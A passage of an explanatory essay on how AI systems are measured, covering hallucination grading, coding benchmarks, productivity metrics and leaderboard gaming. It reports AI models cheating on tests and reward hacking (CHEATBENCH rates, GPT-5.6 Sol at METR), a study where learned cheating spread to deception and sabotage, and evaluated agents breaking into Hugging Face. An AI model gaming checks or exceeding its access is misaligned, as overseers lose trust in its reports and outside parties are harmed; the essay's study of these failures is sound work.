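The courts may never decide whether the metric caused the harm. The consumer protection claims depend largely on what OpenAI told the public. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for criminal use of factual information. In late November, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the amended claims.

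Many of the private cases are now coordinated in a single California proceeding. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death over three months of conversations about philosophy, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Those conversations continued for more than two months after GPT-4o left the app, so GPT-4o can't account for all of them. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The eight states' claims were also still allegations on 4 December, when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) wrote about them in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

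## Right-or-wrong grading as a measure of knowledge

Developers can avoid relying on users' opinions by asking a model questions with known answers. Most benchmarks of this kind give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, then report the share of right answers, called accuracy. Developers want a model that knows a lot and that people can rely on when it answers. Accuracy measures only the first, because "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer both score zero.

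In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why chatbots still make things up. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. When they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

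A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is 1/365 of a point, while an honest "I don't know" scores 0. On any question graded this way, a guess never scores less than an abstention, and on average it scores more if it has any chance of being right. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a model will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

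### Errors that begin in pretraining

The paper separately argues that false statements first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This argument would hold even if nobody graded the model.

A model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but it has to learn each birthday separately. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen only once as the rough chance that the next item will be new. A pretrained model that imitates the text closely will state birthdays about as often as the text does, even when it never saw the birthday and has to make one up. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

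This follows from a more general result. A model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when the same model is used to classify statements as valid or invalid, if half of the statements it classifies are errors.

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers also train models after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, and the argument about grading is meant to explain why that training hasn't solved the problem.

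### A penalty for wrong answers

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and t the confidence below which a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Right-or-wrong grading gives the same answer +0.6.

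| Threshold t | Penalty | Answer 20% likely to be right | 60% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, including in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, calls this an "open rubric". A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't adjust to it, and developers can complain that the examiner chose the wrong one.

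### How popular benchmarks grade

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors scores 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help solve the problem scores 3 or 4. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one containing a hallucination.

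Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards has since stopped updating. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) finds that none of the four benchmarks it examines rewards abstention either. It adds that a benchmark's grading has a more direct effect when developers also train on its questions. When a model trains on mathematics problems, for example, a reply that doesn't contain the expected number gets no reward, so the model never learns that abstaining can be rewarded.

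Even when a benchmark records abstentions, companies may not report them. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, classifies each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, but according to the *Nature* paper, the headline figure is often accuracy alone.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

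OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than the newer one but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. If each wrong answer lost a point, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, both below the zero that a program would score by always replying "I don't know".

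A model can also score higher on accuracy without knowing more. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, first without telling the models how answers would be scored. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to guess.

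### Why accuracy stays the headline number

Right-or-wrong grading doesn't require anyone to agree on how bad an error is. It produces a single percentage that a company can compare with its competitors' results, and the main leaderboards already use it. If a company makes its model more cautious, the model will probably fall in those rankings.

The *Nature* paper measured this downside using a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The error rates in the table are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty of 1.

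| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removes 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 right ones. A team that looked only at accuracy would reject it. The company would see the lost accuracy in its next benchmark report, whereas each wrong answer does it little harm, because the user has to discover the mistake and deal with the consequences.

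When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers in that case rather than abstain.

These results show that guessing raises accuracy and that a useful fix for hallucinations can lower it, but they don't measure how many of today's hallucinations would disappear if the benchmarks changed. OpenAI's summary says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

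### A trivia question and a drug dose

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would equal the ratio of its harm to the benefit of a right answer. Suppose a wrong answer to a trivia question does half as much harm as a right answer does good, while a wrong answer about a drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. The model should answer the trivia question if it is more than 33% confident, and the dose question only if it is more than 99% confident. The table compares these cases with a benchmark that uses a penalty of 3 for every question.

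| Chance of being right | Value of answering, trivia | Value of answering, drug dose | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.40 | −39.00 | −0.60 |
| 90% | +0.85 | −9.00 | +0.60 |

The benchmark penalises a helpful guess about trivia and rewards a dangerous answer about a drug dose. Raising the penalty for wrong answers would make the benchmark more useful for dose questions but less useful for trivia. Dose errors also differ in harm. A tenfold overdose is worse than a slight underdose, and a pharmacist may catch an error that a parent at home would miss. The patient may also be someone who never used the chatbot.

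Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties based on real harm are "impractical" because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. An open rubric avoids this problem by testing whether a model adjusts to the stakes stated in the question. But they also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. In ordinary use, a model has to judge the stakes itself, and testing that would require someone to quantify the harm.

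### Overconfidence and too many refusals

A threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers it rates as 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but later training can make their calibration worse. If answers rated 90% likely to be right were right only 60% of the time, a model facing a penalty of 3 would still give them and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Without the two-answer check, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the rule, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Accuracy would have hidden this overconfidence, which is a good reason to test with penalties, but telling a model the rule is clearly not enough to make it follow the rule well.

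Users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and they might also dislike one that keeps declining to answer. Neither paper by Kalai and colleagues tests this. On the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the time, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the time. *KGHaluBench* warns that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and recommends that a model that declines should tell the user where to find reliable information.

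Abstention did reduce errors in the same test. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30% of the questions, compared with 59% for Gemma.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, and the total is scaled to between −100 and 100. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only two others scored above zero, and the rest scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

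Scores have since risen a lot. According to Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't comparable with these. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised test with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

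Ranking the models by accuracy would give a different order. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it gets about 22% wrong. A similar calculation shows that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. The next table shows their scores under other penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
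| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. The figures are approximate, and either model might abstain more if the question stated a higher penalty.

Two models with the same net score can differ just as much. On the older questions, Gemini 4 Argon got 51% right and GPT-6 Astra 63%, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Its figures imply that Argon got about 7% wrong and Astra about 19%, so both have a net score (right minus wrong) of about 44. Someone asking about a drug dose should prefer Argon because it gives fewer wrong answers.

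Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't get right. A model can lower this rate by refusing to answer. In September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. The net score is harder to game because refusing every question earns only 0.

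The headline rankings have begun to penalize errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey, and added AA-Omniscience. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggests that a low hallucination score could become a selling point, which would give companies a commercial reason to reduce errors.

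OpenAI's own record is mixed. About seven months after its researchers published their diagnosis, its new GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 20, so it got about 37% of the questions wrong and left only about 6% without a full answer. A developer that chose models for their accuracy could easily end up with one like this, but these results don't show that OpenAI did so.

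Other tests use stricter penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search a collection of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because the goal is to measure how they behave as sold. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards such products for guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

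### Training models to abstain

Developers can put the same incentive into training. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer has the same effect as the penalty rule, because answering has the higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward matters because at t = 0.9, a model maximizes its expected score by withholding even answers that are 85% likely to be right.

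This training also needs a way to recognise an abstention, which a model can phrase in many ways. *TIAR* (2026) tests another training method on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that includes questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. A language model classifies each reply as an abstention or an answer, and grades the answers for correctness. In an earlier check, this judge matched human labels 82.3% of the time. A developer who trained a model against such a judge would risk the same over-optimisation as with a reward model. For instance, the model might learn to add a phrase that the judge counts as an abstention and then guess anyway.

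## Passing tests as a measure of working software

Anyone can run code to see whether it works, so assessing it seems to require neither a rater's opinion nor a judge model. Developers of coding models therefore rely on automatic tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test of a function that adds 20% tax to a price might check that £100 becomes £120. The function could pass that test and still go wrong on refunds if nobody wrote a test for them.

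### Why tests became both the reward and the yardstick

Software teams wrote tests for their own use long before AI, so AI developers already had a large supply. According to *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tests are a practical way to score models because they are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer.

Speed matters even more in training than in evaluation. Human reviewers who spent ten minutes on each of a million attempts at coding tasks would need about 90 years of full-time work. Tests that take ten seconds per attempt could score them all in under three hours on a thousand computers. Developers call training on such scores "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards."

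Somebody has to decide which behaviour a test checks, and they usually do so while thinking about one particular piece of code. The score still looks objective, because confident prose can't raise it as it can with a learned reward model, and because two laboratories that run the same tests on the same code should normally get the same result.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task pairs an issue (a user's report of a bug, or a request) with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other developers normally review before they merge it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring:

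1. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't get the tests.
2. The model writes a change to the code.
3. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the change resolves the issue. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that nothing else broke.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

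A code change can pass every test and still cause problems. Suppose a gym's booking program crashes whenever a customer's date of birth is missing. A model could stop the crash by filling in today's date, and a test that only checks for a crash would pass, even though the program would now record the customer's age as zero. The change might also paste the same forty lines into six files, so that anyone fixing those lines later has to make the same fix six times. It might write customers' details to a file that all the staff can open. A team could write a test for the wrong age once somebody thought of it, but testing whether someone new to the code can understand it is much harder.

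### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 made it into the new set. Scores on this set became a standard figure in model launches.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

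- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model fails if it solves the problem but gives the function any other name.

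The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a good model kept failing, and unfair tests are bound to be more common among those than across the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 16% is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the remaining tasks, and it already exceeds the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The tasks come from public code that companies use for training, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these, the model recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a requirement missing from the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended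 a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 as broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks.

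Some of those tests were too strict, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. So at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. In these cases, an incomplete fix may have passed, or the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

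OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but it also reported the weak tests and the contamination of its own model. The bigger limitation of the February audit is that it started from failures. That works well for finding unfair tests but poorly for finding undeserved passes, because someone has to read the code that passed to find those.

### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

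METR has twice compared test results with human review of the same code. In 2025 its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so about a third of the work remained.

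Four passing submissions is a very small sample, and METR's own staff did the judging. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with better judges. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from five models. The changes covered 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

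METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On that adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing changes. They rejected some over style or a project's conventions, and others because the change broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to check.

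METR notes that each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions would probably fix many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, although METR told them to overlook missing tests, and that instruction favoured the models. The result is good evidence that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues unaided, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model could do with a reviewer's help.

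METR also checked whether the tests wrongly rejected changes. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because 27 tasks is a small sample, OpenAI deliberately picked the hardest tasks, and a change that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for another reason.

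### Models that cheat on tests

The models in those studies mostly tried to solve the problem and fell short. In reward hacking, by contrast, a model passes the tests without doing the work.

Training can teach a model to exploit flaws in tests without anyone intending it, because an attempt that exploits a flaw gets the same reward as an honest one. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task succeed 5% of the time and a shortcut works 60% of the time. Even if the model tries the shortcut only once in ten attempts, shortcuts will make up 57% of the rewarded attempts. Training will then make shortcuts more common, especially on harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed less often.

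*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models take an opportunity to cheat in ten categories of task, from mathematics to board games. In most categories, the researchers give the agent (a model that can open files and run commands) a difficult assignment and plant a clue that leads to something like an answer key. Coming across the clue doesn't count as cheating, but using it does. The software category records whether an agent looks for the existing fix.

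| Agent | Software engineering | Average of ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

The two columns are only loosely related. GPT-6 Sol never looked for an existing fix but cheated in most of the other categories, so a company that checked only the model's coding behaviour would be badly misled. The software column also doesn't measure how often agents exploit weak tests.

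These rates depend on what counts as cheating. The prompts often imply that the agent should work alone, for example by describing a job interview, but they don't forbid anything. Phan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that nobody lists every forbidden act in real life. An explicit reminder not to cheat could reduce the rate substantially but didn't reliably prevent cheating. The rates also depend on the software used to run the model. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate, excluding sycophancy, rose from 42% in its maker's own software to 97% in a general-purpose alternative.

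On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues and partly because they used fewer of the clues they did find.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in situations unlike those tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it kept exploiting them, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the wider misconduct depended on the model treating cheating as wrong. Because the researchers had given the model information about cheating beforehand, the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often it does.

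In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated in August and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Some of the harm from OpenAI's test therefore fell on an outside company.

### Three readings of one model's time horizon

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep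 working. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the two.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
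|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. The attempt is poor evidence for either, since a person who copies an answer may or may not have known it.

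Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. There were few long tasks to begin with. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours depend heavily on extrapolation.

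METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the conventional figure depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected, and the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

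Employers face the same problem when they judge their own developers' work with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month.

He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that using AI raised output by about 46%. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

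A target like this gives people a reason to split one change into three. He and colleagues looked for signs of this, but found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and that the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the number of routine changes. The increase also followed each developer's own adoption of AI, with only a small change when the target was announced. This is fairly convincing evidence against gaming, though it doesn't show that the extra code was worth having.

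The burden fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. If the first column describes early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests then had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and 99 of those 310 had no human review. Under the company's target, all of these counted as productivity once they were merged.

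The available signs of quality didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the share of reverted changes is itself a proxy, and it doesn't count outages, undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

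Less human review might therefore be a sensible way to save effort. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI review improved quality and speed. They used it to understand changes and decide which needed attention. But the extra load can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews, according to the same study. It also describes a sharp disagreement within the profession. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while other developers insist that a person must stay accountable for every change. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, a benefit that a count of reverted changes doesn't measure.

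### From lines of code to software people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what became of the extra code. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where much of the world's code is stored, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

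| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company would conclude that its developers had become 17 times as productive if it measured lines of code, but only 30% more productive if it measured releases. The measured gain shrinks at each stage closer to the user.

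Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for their time. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that code and human effort can't replace each other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, that estimate gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

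with both inputs starting at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21% and tripling it by 24%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. On this account, a better coding model adds little until it also relieves the people at the later stages.

The researchers then checked whether anyone used the new software. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, which include Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps don't reach even a modest audience. This may be because the new apps are worse or because people haven't discovered them yet, and the data can't show which.

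A 30% rise in releases is still large by the standards of most workplace technology. The figures also leave out software that companies write for internal use. A pharmacist could use an AI tool to build a stock checker that saves twenty colleagues hours every week but never appears in an app store.

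## Leaderboard rank as a measure of model quality

Few buyers have time to test dozens of models on their own work, so many start from a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. The best-known one for chatbots, Arena, relies on votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it has since become a company, which was first called LMArena.

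### How votes become a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting procedure. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it, labeling them only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

Counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead gives each model a rating, R, and finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. The method, called the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that voters prefer A to B with probability

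1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is the formula used to train reward models, on a different scale.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

If model A is rated 100 points above model B, and B is rated 100 points above model C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the site has never compared them directly. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, provided that their relative strengths stay the same as the questions change. The questions changed a lot between April 2023 and January 2025, as English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly half. A model that the site retired early keeps a rating based on the older mix.

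### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A high leaderboard rank brings a developer publicity and customers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) add in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that benchmark results influence funding decisions and the direction of research.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its launch text, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download.

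LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena ranked the downloadable version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put that version 32nd.

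Meta labeled the ranked version experimental, so it disclosed part of the difference. But the score appeared in an advertisement for Maverick, and a company that chose Maverick because it ranked second would have received a different model from the one ranked.

### Publishing the best of 27 variants

LMArena also let developers test anonymous versions of a model in private and publish only one score. Singh and colleagues examined records covering 2 million contests and 243 models, and collected another sample in early 2025 to identify anonymous models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google over three months, and none from academic laboratories.

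Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and measures each with a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. By chance alone, the highest-scoring variant will score on average about 20 points above its true rating. A rival that tests only one model, equally good, will finish behind in 27 cases out of 28, because each of the 28 measurements is equally likely to be the highest. The rival's model would have to be about 20 points better to have an even chance of ranking first.

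Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from noise.

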